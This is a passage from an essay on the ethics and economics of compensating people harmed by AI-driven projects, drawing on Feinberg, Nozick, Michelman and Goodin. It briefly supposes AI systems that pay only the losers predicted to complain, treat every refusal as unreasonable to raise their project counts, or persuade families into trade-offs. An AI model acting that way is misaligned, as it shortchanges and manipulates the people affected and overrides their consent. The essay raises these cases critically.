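Only the payments that replace each loss leave nobody worse off. The minimum costs half as much, but half of that money goes to cleaners who lost nothing, and the rest replaces only a quarter of what the other two groups lost. Many people would still prefer the minimum. Leibenluft calls it perverse to give far more help to someone who loses a well-paid job to AI than to a low-paid worker who loses a job for another reason.

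A minimum is also easier to run, because the system needs only people's current earnings. To replace each loss, it has to estimate what each designer would have earned without AI, perhaps for decades, and decide whether AI or a bad year for the company caused the layoff. Leibenluft thinks TAA's administrators spent too much effort keeping the wrong workers out and too little getting the right ones in. He notes that programmes for displaced workers have been much less secure than general social insurance. More people would object if a government abolished a minimum that protected everyone.

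Korinek and Stiglitz suggest judging an innovation by its effects on broad groups and using a safety net for individuals who are still left worse off. Leibenluft similarly favours better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who are unusually harmed.

That extra help does not have to replace a worker's whole loss. If the system makes up every dollar of lost wages, a designer has no financial reason to look for a better-paid job. *Wage insurance* covers part of the gap between the old wage and the new one, but only if the worker takes another job. From 2009, TAA offered it to workers over 50, up to a total of $10,000. Leibenluft describes a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, who compared workers just above and just below the age limit. The insurance raised workers' chances of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, and their total earnings by $18,000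 over four years. The researchers estimated that it brought in more public revenue than it cost. A payment like that would stay well below the $1.67 limit, but it can help people displaced by AI only if other jobs are available.

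## Are losers who are not paid wronged, and does payment remove the wrong?

Not every uncompensated loser is wronged, so we cannot conclude that a designer has been wronged just because AI halved her income and nobody paid her. If a better shop opens across the road and a shopkeeper loses $20,000 in trade, few people would say that the new shop's owner owes him the money. But if a water company saves a town from flooding by diverting a river through one householder's ground floor, causing $20,000 of damage, she has a complaint, even though she has lost no more than the shopkeeper.

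### What the shopkeeper had no claim to

What each loser had a claim to before the loss matters more than anyone's intentions. Intentions do not explain the difference, because the new shop's owner may have set out to take the customers, while the water company may have wished the householder no harm.

Joel Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, separates two things people call a right. A person has a *liberty* to do something if they have no duty to refrain from it. They have a *claim-right* if other people also have a duty not to interfere. The shopkeeper has a liberty to sell to his customers, but so does his rival. A claim-right to keep his customers would give him a say over where other people shop. The householder's claim-right not to have a river in her kitchen leaves everyone else free to do almost anything they like. Robert Nozick draws a similar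 line in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where an act that makes other people worse off may be prohibited only if it also crosses the boundary of their rights.

The law is an inconsistent guide to that boundary. In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the legal scholar Frank Michelman collected American cases on when the government has to pay for the losses it causes. It had to compensate a landowner if its military jets flew low over the land, but several courts held that it owed nothing if the jets did the same harm while flying just to one side. A highway department would very likely pay for taking a foot or two of unused frontage, but might not pay for ruining a business by redirecting traffic. By that standard, the twenty households beside the freight route could collect if a lorry damaged their hedges, but perhaps not if lorries woke them every night.

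The twenty households have a further ground for complaint that the shopkeeper lacks. Customers who change shops do not have to be impartial between the two owners, but a council, or an AI system acting for one, is supposed to serve all residents, including those it chooses to burden. Even without a legal right to quiet, the twenty can ask why they should put up with noise so that the other eighty households can have deliveries. The shopkeeper could object in the same way if the system assigned customers to shops.

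### The argument from unfair imposition

The twenty might set out their complaint like this:

1. The system imposes a cost on a person for other people's benefit.
2. The person did not consent.
3. The benefit could have paid for the cost.
4. Therefore, withholding payment treats the person unfairly.

As it stands, the argument also counts as wronged some losers who have no complaint. Suppose a factory dumps waste in a river, and the system orders it to stop. The order costs the factory money for the benefit of people downstream, the owner did not agree to it, and the people downstream gain enough to pay him. But he had no right to dump waste there, so he has no complaint if they don't pay him. Feinberg makes a similar point about self-defence, where nobody thinks we owe compensation to the heirs of an aggressor we had to kill.

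The first premise therefore has to be that the system takes something to which the person had a justified claim. Whether the claim was justified is often the hardest part to settle. Harrod's landlords lost income when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, but that income had come from a tax on other people's bread. A landlord whose family had held the same fields for centuries had a weak claim to keep it, while someone who had paid more for land in 1845 because the tax was expected to stay had a better one. Michelman traces this kind of claim to Jeremy Bentham, who thought of property as a set of expectations founded on existing rules, though Michelman adds that not all expectations are justified.

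The premise also fails if the same rule burdens and benefits everyone. Michelman's example is a rule that restricts a large area to housing. Each owner loses the chance to open a garage but gains neighbours who can't open one either. An owner who gains as much as he gives up bears no net loss for other people's benefit. This argument doesn't apply to the twenty households, because their $120 loss is net of anything they gain from the freight.

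### Did they agree in advance?

Some losers did consent. *The Assumption of Risk Argument* (Katz, 1990) begins with a person who buys a lottery ticket, loses and would not think of complaining, and asks why people who took other risks feel entitled to complain. Part of the answer is surely that the lottery player knew roughly what he was buying and could have kept his dollar. But a resident can avoid the risk of a freight route only by living where no council would ever want one.

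Richard Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, extended the idea of consent to people who never bought a ticket. He argued that people in effect consent in advance to rules that benefit them on average, even if a rule later harms them. Suppose nobody in the district knows yet where the lorries will go. Under a rule of opening worthwhile routes without paying anyone, each household would face the earlier gamble, with an average gain of $16 but a 20% chance of losing $120. It would have good reason to accept that rule if the only alternative were no freight at all. Accepting the gamble is supposed to be enough to justify the rule, so this argument, unlike the one that gains and losses even out over many projects, does not require the losers ever to come out ahead.

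In *Why Efficiency?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. For example, a woman might have been willing to sell her raffle ticket for $2 on Friday, but nobody asked. If the ticket wins $1,000 on Saturday, nobody can demand the prize for $2 on the grounds that she would have agreed the day before. The sale would have been in her interest on Friday, so she had a reason to make it, but that does not show that she made it.

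Posner's argument is harder to defend if payments are cheap to administer, because people choosing in advance could then choose a better rule. If the system opens the route, charges the gainers and pays the losers, it can give each of the 100 households a certain gain of $16. That is the same average gain without the one-in-five chance of losing $120. Even if administering the payments costs $2 per household, many people would prefer a certain $14 to the gamble. So if hypothetical agreement carries any moral weight, it may support paying. Posner's rules also aim at wealth, and *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency* argues that pursuing wealth systematically can make everyone worse off, because wealth and welfare differ.

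*Uncompensated Takings* describes a related proposal from a group of legal scholars, who think the government should not have to pay for property it takes because owners could buy private insurance. They expect this to lower administrative costs and to stop the prospect of compensation from distorting landowners' plans for their property. In the freight district, each household would pay a premium of at least $24, which is 20% of $120. An insured household on the route would get its $120 back but not the $24, so it would have helped pay for its own compensation. An insured household elsewhere would be $26 ahead. The losers could also buy insurance only before anyone knew the route, because afterwards no insurer would charge them less than the full loss.

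An election does not supply the missing consent either. If the district votes 80 to 20 for freight, the vote may give the council the authority to open the route. But the minority agreed at most to let the majority decide, and that is not the same as agreeing to bear the resulting losses.

### When "it was impracticable" stops being an excuse

The third premise, that the benefit could have paid for the cost, answers the excuse "we could not have paid you." A planner who says this may mean that the project was not worth enough, in which case he should not have approved it, or that finding and paying everyone would have cost too much, which is sometimes a good reason. The premise is not what makes an unpaid loss unfair. If the freight were worth only $1,000 to the eighty and still cost the twenty $2,400, the twenty would have a stronger complaint, even though the gains could not have covered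 their losses.

Michelman worked out when it is a good reason. He compared three quantities:

- *Efficiency gains* are the project's total surplus, such as the $1,600 from night freight.
- *Settlement costs* are the time, effort and resources needed to settle the claims, including other claims that officials could not easily tell apart from them.
- *Demoralisation costs* are the extra distress that losers and their sympathisers feel because nobody offers compensation, plus the production lost when they, or onlookers who fear being next, work and invest less.

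The payments are not on the list because they only move money. A project that harms some people incurs either settlement costs or demoralisation costs. Michelman's utilitarian rule is to choose the smaller cost, and to drop the project if that cost exceeds the gains. The rule gives the following results in the freight district for some possible costs.

| Settlement costs | Demoralisation costs | Recommendation |
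|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $900 | Open the route without paying |
| $200 | $900 | Open the route and pay |
| $2,000 | $1,800 | Keep the route closed |

An AI system that cuts the cost of settling from $2,000 to $200 moves the district from the first row to the second. Cheaper payment probably affects the other column too. Michelman suggests that people can live with random misfortune, which they can insure against or ignore, but remain anxious if a majority can single them out, though he admits that this is an assumption about psychology. If he is right, a loss will look much more like exploitation when the majority could easily have compensated for it than when it could do little about it. A resident who would have accepted going unpaid in 1967 may be furious if the system could have paid her immediately.

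The utilitarian rule is unattractive in one respect, because demoralisation depends on people finding out that a loser was not paid. Michelman describes conservation officials who ban travel across a wilderness, first by air and then by overland vehicle, so that a man has to close his small hunting and fishing camp because he can no longer reach it. A utilitarian administrator might refuse to pay him if few people would hear of the case. An AI system would be far better equipped to withhold payment in this way. If it could predict that only six of the twenty households would ever complain, it could pay those six and keep the $1,680 that would have gone to the other fourteen.

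Michelman thought fairness clearly required paying the owner of the camp. His second test, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, asks what a loser could accept if he took a long view and assumed the same practice applied to everyone. Refusing to pay him is fair if he ought to be able to see how the refusal fits a consistent practice that exposes people like him to less risk than a practice of paying would. If losers are always paid, the cost of settling claims could stop good projects from which he might have gained, but if they are not paid, he could bear a large loss alone. When settling claims costs almost nothing, the first risk nearly disappears, and exposing him to the second becomes hard to justify.

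The excuse of impracticability therefore loses its force as payment becomes easy, at least for people who had a claim in the first place. Easy payment does not create a claim, so the new shop would owe its rival nothing even if it could send him $20,000 with two taps on a phone.

### The hiker and the cabin

Even if the planner was right to open the route, the losers may still have a complaint, as a well-known example from Feinberg suggests. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a cabin locked and boarded up for the winter. She breaks a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. She is surely justified in doing this, yet almost everyone would agree that she should pay for the window, the food and the furniture.

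Feinberg explains this with a distinction he borrows from the philosopher Judith Thomson. To *infringe* a right is to act against it, and to *violate* a right is to infringe it wrongly. The hiker infringed the owner's property rights without violating them. One could say instead that his rights contain an exception for blizzards, so that she infringed nothing. But Feinberg thinks it would then be hard to explain why she owes him compensation. He would be someone she might help out of sympathy or charity, and compensation is a different thing. (One could also say that she owes him because she benefited at his expense, whether or not she infringed a right. That explanation would serve the twenty households just as well.)

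If this is correct, the system can be right to open the freight route and still owe the twenty losers their $2,400. Their claim does not depend on the system having made a mistake. It also does not depend on their needing help, so a guaranteed minimum income does not settle it. Similarly, the hiker has to pay for the cabin owner's window even if the owner is a millionaire.

The example gives much less support to letting an AI system do anything it can pay for. The hiker would have died outside. If she had broken into the cabin to save $50 on a hotel, and left enough money to cover everything, most of us would still think she had wronged the owner. Making deliveries cheaper is more like saving money on a hotel than like surviving a blizzard.

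### Why paying in full may not be enough

Nozick asks why we do not allow people to cross another person's boundaries whenever they fully compensate that person.

One of Nozick's answers is that paying only full compensation divides the gains unfairly and arbitrarily. If a system may take a resident's quiet and pay her just enough to leave her no worse off, it always buys at the lowest price she would accept, and the other side gets the whole surplus. Nozick contrasts full compensation with *market compensation*, the price the two sides would have reached if they had negotiated first. He thinks the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

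Nozick's other main answer is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But suppose a man tells a woman, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises her $2,000 if he does. She will spend the month jumping at noises behind her, even if he offers $500 more than it would take to compensate her for the injury. Nozick finds this puzzling, since the injury and the payment together would leave her better off. He suggests that people fear part of a package, such as the pain, whatever they think of the whole. Other people who know that such acts are allowed will be afraid too, and nobody compensates those who are never injured.

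Only some boundary crossings produce this fear. Nozick would not spend a month dreading that someone might borrow his car and pay him fully for the inconvenience. Night freight is probably more like the borrowed car than the broken arm. A system that could move any family out of its home at a week's notice, at a price the family would have accepted, is more like the broken arm, because every family in the city would know it could be moved next, even though nobody would end up worse off by the usual measure.

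Nozick adds that a general permission to cross boundaries for a price uses people as means and lets others thwart their plans arbitrarily. He nevertheless accepts that some crossings without consent are permissible if payment follows, when getting consent first is impossible or very expensive for some reason other than the person's refusal. His examples include a victim whom nobody can identify without surveying a whole population, and one who is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. He does not think a crossing is justified merely because asking first costs slightly more than paying afterwards.

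AI agents make this condition harder to meet because they make it easier to ask people for consent as well as to pay them. If an agent can quickly contact all twenty households, a planner can no longer say that he paid without asking because asking was impracticable. A household that refuses has not made consent expensive to obtain in Nozick's sense.

Nozick used these ideas to argue that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this project fails at every step. The points about price and fear could still hold even if it does, since they apply to anyone with the power to take and pay.

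### A right to refuse and a right to be paid

The standard legal terms for this choice come from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). Once the law has decided who is entitled to something, it also has to decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy it without asking if they pay a value set by a court or other public body. Some entitlements are *inalienable*, which means the holder may not sell them.

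A central AI system that opens a route and sends money automatically gives the residents only the protection of a liability rule, while a system of bargaining agents that needs every household's agreement gives them the protection of a property rule. Each household can end up with $130 and the same noise under either system, but it could have refused only under the second.

Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law does not rely on property rules alone. They imagine a town of 100,000 people that wants to turn a tract of land called Guidacres into a park. Each citizen would pay $100 on average, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total. The park is clearly worthwhile, but it will not happen if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000. The town avoids this problem if it can set a price and take the land.

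The weakness of a liability rule is that the price is set without knowing what the property is worth to its owner. An owner called Taney says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place, and Calabresi and Melamed see no reliable way to tell. American law generally pays market value. Lee (2013), in *Just Undercompensation*, notes that most people assume this underpays owners unfairly, and that a common remedy is to add a fixed percentage. A 10% bonus would raise the payment for each plot to $11,000. Taney would still be $1,000 short, while an owner who would have sold for $8,000 would get $3,000 more than the plot was worth to him.

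Suppose an AI system overcame this difficulty, knew for certain that Taney would accept $12,000, took the plot and sent him exactly that. His complaint would be much smaller, but he could still make Dworkin's point that he would have agreed and nobody asked him, and only asking him could answer that. He could also object that the system used its knowledge of his lowest price to pay him no more, though a higher payment would answer this complaint.

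One might try to include the first complaint in the payment. If a resident would sell her quiet for $120 but would need $200 to feel no worse off when someone takes it without asking, then full compensation is $200, and that is the right figure to use if the system overrides her. Overriding her then costs $80 more than asking, which is a good reason to ask.

### One refusal against 10,000 households

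The obvious objection to requiring consent is that it lets a few people block what nearly everyone needs. Suppose a town of 10,000 households can protect itself from floods only by building a barrier across one field. The field is worth $60,000, the town offers its owner $500,000, and he refuses. Under a property rule, which requires his consent, the households stay exposed to floods, though they did not consent to this and nobody compensates them for it.

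The town is in roughly the hiker's position. It faces serious danger, has nowhere else to go and wants something that money can largely replace. If the hiker may break into the cabin and pay afterwards, it is hard to see why the town may not take the field and pay for it. The owner would then lose his veto but keep his claim to compensation. If the town wanted the field only for a small convenience, an owner who refused would merely be declining to help, as a customer may decline to shop somewhere.

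The eighty households that want night freight are not in that position. They want cheaper deliveries and lose only $50 each if the twenty refuse. An AI system should therefore need the residents' agreement for ordinary freight, but perhaps not for ambulances or for food after an earthquake. Calabresi and Melamed point out that the law already mixes its rules like this. A property rule protects a house against a private buyer, but only a liability rule protects the same house against a government that needs the land, and its owner cannot validly sell it when drunk.

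Many projects fall in between, including the park at Guidacres and most railways. Nozick concedes that saying the benefits must be "great enough" is of little help without a social mechanism for deciding when they are. An AI system is poorly suited to decide this if its designers also judge it by how many projects it completes, because that would reward it for finding every need urgent and every refusal unreasonable. A court or an elected body could decide whether the need is serious enough and leave the system to look for other sites, ask the owners and work out the payments.

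People who lose their veto can still keep some control. *Optional Law in Property* describes a long debate over whether property rules are more efficient when bargaining is easy, as Calabresi and Melamed thought. Some of their critics prefer liability rules that work like a *put option*, a right to make someone else buy at a set price, while several property scholars reply that property rules should remain the default. Adding such an option to the payments would suit a route that must open despite residents' objections. Each household could either stay and take the payment for noise or require the project to buy its house at the price it would have fetched before anyone announced the plan. The household could not stop the lorries, but the system would no longer decide for it that money was an acceptable substitute for a quiet home.

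## Which losses can money or other resources not make good?

So far, full compensation has meant a payment that leaves a person no worse off by their own preferences. A payment can meet that standard without giving the person anything like what they lost. If a lorry knocks down a tree that a man planted when his daughter was born, $3,000 and a good holiday might leave him as content as before, even though neither replaces the tree.

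### Another car, another home

The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), distinguishes two kinds of compensation. *Means-replacing compensation* gives people another way to pursue the ends they already had, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. *Ends-displacing compensation* gives them something different to enjoy, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement. Both aim to make people as well off as before, but the cruise leaves the bereaved person "differently off".

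Unless the owner of a car was fond of it, money can easily make good its loss, because she can buy another just like it. Goodin thinks paying market value works mainly because the owner can replace what she lost, and less because a market price makes the loss easier to measure.

A home is harder to replace. The Roskill Commission, which looked for a site for a third London airport, asked residents what price would be just high enough to compensate them for moving to another area. Eight per cent said they would not move at any price. The economist E. J. Mishan suspected that a good interviewer might have persuaded them to name a figure, perhaps £50,000 or even £5 million, though he thought some older or unworldly people might really have had no price. Goodin accepts that anyone who received £5 million for a £5,000 house would be better off in some sense, but he takes the residents to have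 meant that no amount of money could replace things like lost friends.

When someone loses a limb, money can replace some of what they could do before by paying for an artificial leg, retraining and a car with hand controls. Some of the help has to be provided publicly instead of as cash, such as a ramp at the council building for a man who used to attend meetings there. The pain and the lost abilities remain. Goodin cites an Oxford study of 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in the UK, of which only four or five paid anything for such losses. In one sample of out-of-court settlements, the average payment for them was £973, although nearly 40% of the cases involved a permanent disability. Goodin regards these sums as tokens.

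A way of life is even harder to replace, because it usually depends on other people. Suppose a dam will flood a valley where forty families farm, and each family receives $200,000, enough to buy an equally good farm elsewhere. If they buy farms in thirty different places, the village is gone. Separate payments can't replace it, however large they are, because no family can buy a village on its own. An AI system could come closer to replacing it by finding one large tract and offering to move everyone there together, if such a tract exists and most of the families want to go.

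### Equally satisfied with a different life

An economist might ask why the kind of compensation matters. An *indifference curve* joins all the combinations of goods that a person rates as equally good. If a payment puts someone back on the curve they were on before the loss, it should not matter where on the curve they end up, and a different pleasure is often cheaper than a close substitute for what they lost.

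Goodin replies that these curves don't distinguish between two reasons for being indifferent. A traveller may be indifferent between two roads because both lead to the same town in the same time. She may also be indifferent between a trip to Glasgow and a trip to Edinburgh because she would enjoy them equally, but if she was going to Glasgow to see someone, a trip to Edinburgh would not replace it.

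Suppose a violinist loses the use of a hand and receives enough money to take up sailing. She rates her new life as highly as the old one. Goodin gives two reasons why she may still have a complaint. The loss broke up a life she had built around music, and someone else decided that she would give that life up. Painters who sell unique pictures also part with something irreplaceable, but they choose to do so.

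The point about a broken-up life is weaker than the point about choice, since some people like to start again. But the point about choice can also count against insisting on a close substitute. If the system gives a blind man only a guide dog when he would rather have cash, it ignores his choice. The system should offer the closest substitute it can find and let him exchange it for money.

By the usual definition, the payment to the violinist is actual compensation, and if nobody else loses, the change is a Pareto improvement. Goodin concludes that a planner still can't tell her she has no grounds for complaint. He does not conclude that the planner must stop, because there may be other good reasons for the project.

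He concludes that preventing an irreplaceable loss is better than compensating for it. He borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that lowers her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. This suggests that avoiding the loss of a breast is worth $100,000 to her. But she might sensibly insure only against the medical bills, because money would not restore the breast. A system that estimated people's losses from the insurance they buy would therefore spend far too little on prevention.

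### When no sum is large enough

In the earlier example of quiet hours, a household's well-being was its spare money multiplied by its hours of quiet, so enough money could make up for any loss that left the household some quiet. Hammond calls a change an individual catastrophe if no finite sum could make up for it.

Suppose a woman's well-being is

h × m/(m + 20),

where h is her health on a scale from 0 to 10 and m is her yearly income in thousands of dollars. More income always helps, but the fraction never reaches 1, so her well-being always stays below h. At first she is in perfect health and earns $20,000, which gives her a well-being of 10 × 20/40 = 5. The table shows how much extra income would return her to 5 after an accident.

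| Health after the accident | Extra income needed each year |
|---|---|
| 8 | about $13,300 |
| 6 | $80,000 |
| 5.1 | $980,000 |
| 5 or less | no sum is enough |

If the accident reduced her health to 4, no payment could compensate her. But she would pay at most $15,000 a year to prevent it, because she has only $20,000. An analyst who measured her loss by what she would pay would record a large but ordinary cost and miss that it could not be compensated. Hammond warns applied economists that the money measure of a loss has no value in such cases.

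Death is the extreme case, since a payment afterwards can help only the family.

### Refusing to compare

A person may also refuse money because she thinks it should not be weighed against what she would lose. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Suppose a woman can't decide between living near her sister and taking a job in another city that pays $50,000 more. If she still can't decide when the job offers another $500, she was not indifferent between the two options, because the extra money would then have settled the matter.

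Raz also thought that refusing to put a price on some relationships is part of having them. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to spend a month away from their husband or wife, though they might take a job that kept them away just as long. On Raz's view these responses are consistent, because someone who treats a marriage as tradable for cash has misunderstood what a marriage is.

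Goodin doubts that infinite value or incommensurability explains why compensation fails. If something had infinite value, we would have to refuse to give up even a tiny amount of it for any gain in anything less valuable, and hardly anything is like that. He also thinks incommensurability makes hard choices look too easy. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Resistance. Goodin argues that if neither choice is better, the student might as well toss a coin.

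Raz's defenders can reply that tossing a coin makes sense when two options are equal, and the student's options aren't. This seems right, but it leaves an AI system without a number for the loss. Entering the loss as zero would ignore it, and entering it as infinite would let one person's objection outweigh any number of lives. Since the system can't include the refusal in a sum, it has to treat it as information about which options to look for.

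### When an offer of money makes people angrier

In 1970 Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. According to *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997), economists such as Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that payment would add to people's existing reasons for giving.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, first without mentioning money and then with an offer of compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports the results of both surveys.

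| Residents surveyed | Would accept the site without payment | Would accept it with payment |
|---|---|---|
| 305 | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| 206 | 41.0% | 27.4% |

Support fell by about half in the larger survey and by a third in the smaller one. The size of the offer made no difference, even when it was worth thousands of dollars a person. The usual explanation is that many residents had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, and the money turned it into a deal they did not like.

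Other explanations are possible. A large payment may make people suspect that the site is dangerous, and better information about the risks might then help. The questions were also hypothetical, so nobody gave up real money by refusing. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) surveyed later research and found compelling evidence that payments can weaken people's other motives and, under some conditions, strengthen them. But several studies have found no weakening, and some incentives have increased blood donations. The effect is probably smaller for night freight than for nuclear waste, because few people think they have a civic duty to help their neighbours get cheaper deliveries.

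Offering money for something people regard as sacred can make matters worse. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about, but some also said that their people should never make such a trade, however great the benefit. These *moral absolutists* made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

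The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment with students, the basic version required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added a payment from Israel of $1,000 a year to every Palestinian family for ten years. In the third, instead of paying, Israel would formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

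The money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. The symbolic concession reduced the absolutists' hostility. Among settlers, a similar concession by the Palestinians cut the odds of strong support for violence by three quarters, which would turn a 50% chance into 20%. Participants did not think the symbolic concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so practical benefits probably don't explain the change.

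The participants were reacting to hypothetical deals, so nobody turned down actual money. In a 2018 article for Library of Social Science, Atran reports that offers also backfired in research that included Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. This is useful support, but it comes from the same group of researchers.

Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people find it morally offensive to be asked what their children or friendships are worth in money. In one experiment, Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy in the end. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

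A compensation system could therefore do harm just by asking every household to price everything it cares about. It would be better to ask first whether a household is willing to discuss money at all.

### How to tell a refusal from a bargaining position

A resident who says that no sum would be enough may only be hoping for a larger one. Ginges and colleagues note that some researchers call sacred values "pseudosacred", because people in laboratory experiments often give them up when keeping them would require a large enough sacrifice. Those participants were mostly North American students considering unrealistic situations, whereas the settlers and refugees in Ginges and colleagues' study were considering their own homes and land.

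People's reactions to a better offer can help show whether their refusal is sincere or a bargaining tactic. More money should make a bargainer more willing to accept, but it may make someone who sincerely refuses angrier. An apology should do little for a person who only wants cash. The absolutists reacted to both higher offers and apologies as sincere people would. They also had less reason to bluff than a negotiator, because their answers could not raise an actual offer.

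Residents who expect a payment have a reason to bluff, so the system needs a test that makes bluffing costly. Suppose it wants to put a loading bay outside one woman's house and needs only her consent. She states the least she would accept, and then the system draws a price at random between $0 and $1,000. If the price is at least as high as her figure, she receives it and the bay opens. Otherwise, nothing happens. If her real minimum is $300, claiming that no sum would be enough costs her $245 on average. If she still refuses, her refusal is more believable, at least about the loading bay.

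People who sincerely refuse a trade-off can also change their minds later. Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. An AI system that is good with words might therefore get a family to agree to almost anything without reducing their loss.

A real concession differs from an offer of money. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Scott Atran and Robert Axelrod, suggests ways to overcome the barriers that sacred values create in negotiations. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, and then they could talk about negotiating over the right of return. He left room for negotiation without putting a cash price on the right.

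### Rank can't go up for everyone

Some goods are valuable only because other people have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called them *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Examples include being the best surgeon in a hospital or owning the only house with a view of the sea.

Suppose Anna earns $60,000 and Ben earns $50,000, and each cares only about earning more than the other. A new AI tool raises Ben's income to $70,000. Anna needs more than $10,000 to get ahead of Ben again, but then Ben loses his new lead. No set of payments can put both of them ahead, even if the AI system has unlimited money.

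The problem is less severe if people care about other things too. Ben might happily take second place for $5,000 if he would rather have a new kitchen. Anna might also find another group in which she comes first, such as a choir where nobody knows what she earns. But if AI makes a profession's skills ordinary, everyone in that profession loses standing. Replacing their salaries would not restore it, because it depended on doing something other people could not.

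### People who can't receive or use a payment

Some losers cannot be paid because they have died. *Compensating for impoverishing injustices of the distant past* considers the claims of victims, if they are still alive, and of their descendants. Paying a dead victim's grandchildren may repair harm that they inherited, but it does not compensate the victim.

People who are not born yet can receive money later. At 2% interest above inflation, a fund needs about $305 today to pay $1,000 in 60 years. That could cover a future repair bill, but it could not bring back an extinct species. A large decision may also change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. These children would not have existed without the decision, so a payment has no level of well-being to return them to. The system can still assess whether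 their lives will go well, but not by comparing them with how the same children would otherwise have fared.

Other losers are alive but can't use the money. Goodin notes that courts have awarded damages to people whose brain injuries left them unaware of what they had lost. The award can't restore any pleasure to them, so he explains it as a deterrent, on the principle that "it should not be cheaper to kill than to maim".

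An AI system that measures harm only by the compensation it would pay could violate that principle. Suppose one factory design would injure ten workers who each need $200,000 of care, and another would kill ten workers whose families would each receive $50,000. The deadly design would cost $1.5 million less in compensation. The system should therefore count the harm separately from the compensation that anyone can usefully receive.

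### One resident who will accept no sum

Suppose nineteen of the twenty households beside the route in the freight district would accept $120 each. The ill resident, for whom broken sleep would be dangerous, lives in the twentieth, and she won't accept any amount. If the lorries pass her house as planned, the result is not a Pareto improvement, even if the eighty households that benefit gain $4 billion instead of $4,000.

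Such people are probably common enough to affect most large projects. If each household had an 8% chance of refusing any price, as in the Roskill survey, there would be an 81% chance of at least one refusal among twenty. If the rate were only 0.8%, a project that harmed 1,000 households would still be almost certain to include someone whom money could not compensate. (Losing some sleep is usually less serious than losing a home, so the rate for freight should be lower.)

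But the system can do more than send money. The table gives some possible costs and benefits. In each case the nineteen households receive exactly what they need.

| Decision | Left over after paying the nineteen | Is the ill resident harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the lorries past her house | $1,720 | yes |
| Send them round her end of the street, for $600 | $1,120 | no |
| Stop at 11 p.m., which cuts gains by 40% and losses by half | $1,260 | no |
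| Build her a soundproof bedroom, for $900 | $820 | no |
| Keep the street quiet | $0 | no |

Stopping the lorries at 11 p.m. leaves the most money of any option that doesn't harm her. It gives up $460 of the surplus, so the eighty gain less than they would if the lorries ran all night, but they still gain. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis could easily miss this option if it considered only the original plan. A system that can redesign routes and timetables quickly is much more likely to find one like it.

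Offering a remedy in kind also makes exaggeration less tempting. A healthy neighbour may claim to be ill to get $5,000, but fewer people would do so to get two weeks of building work in their bedroom.

The best remedy depends on why the person refuses. If a family objects because the lorries would pass a burial ground during a religious festival, soundproofing would not help. The haulier could stop the lorries during the festival and apologise for planning the route without asking. The peace-deal experiments suggest that gestures like these might help where money would offend, though the concessions that worked there required the other side to give up something important. An apology that an AI system sends automatically to every address on the route probably would not have the same effect.

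Sometimes every alternative costs more than the project is worth, or nobody can find one. The planner must then either give up the project or impose the loss on the person. As with consent, cheaper deliveries are not a good enough reason to override her, but protecting a whole town from floods may be. Goodin thinks people who lose something irreplaceable should still receive whatever help money can give. But the system should report their loss and not list them as compensated just because they were paid.

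### Risks that should not have a price

Krier keeps risks such as an engineered pandemic out of his market because he regards them as a threat of violence against everyone.

Compensation would not work for a risk such as a pathogen that could kill most of a country's people. After most accidents, the survivors can use their money to help the people who were hurt. After a pandemic that severe, the people who owed compensation may be dead, along with the people they owed it to and the officials who should have collected it. Paying everyone in advance doesn't solve this, since money is worth little to a person who is about to die.

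The limit is hard to apply to smaller risks. Krier would let a family charge diesel lorries a fee because their child has asthma. That fee can compensate for fumes that make the child cough for an hour. But if the fumes cause a fatal attack, the loss is as final for that child as a pandemic would be, and the fee goes to the parents.

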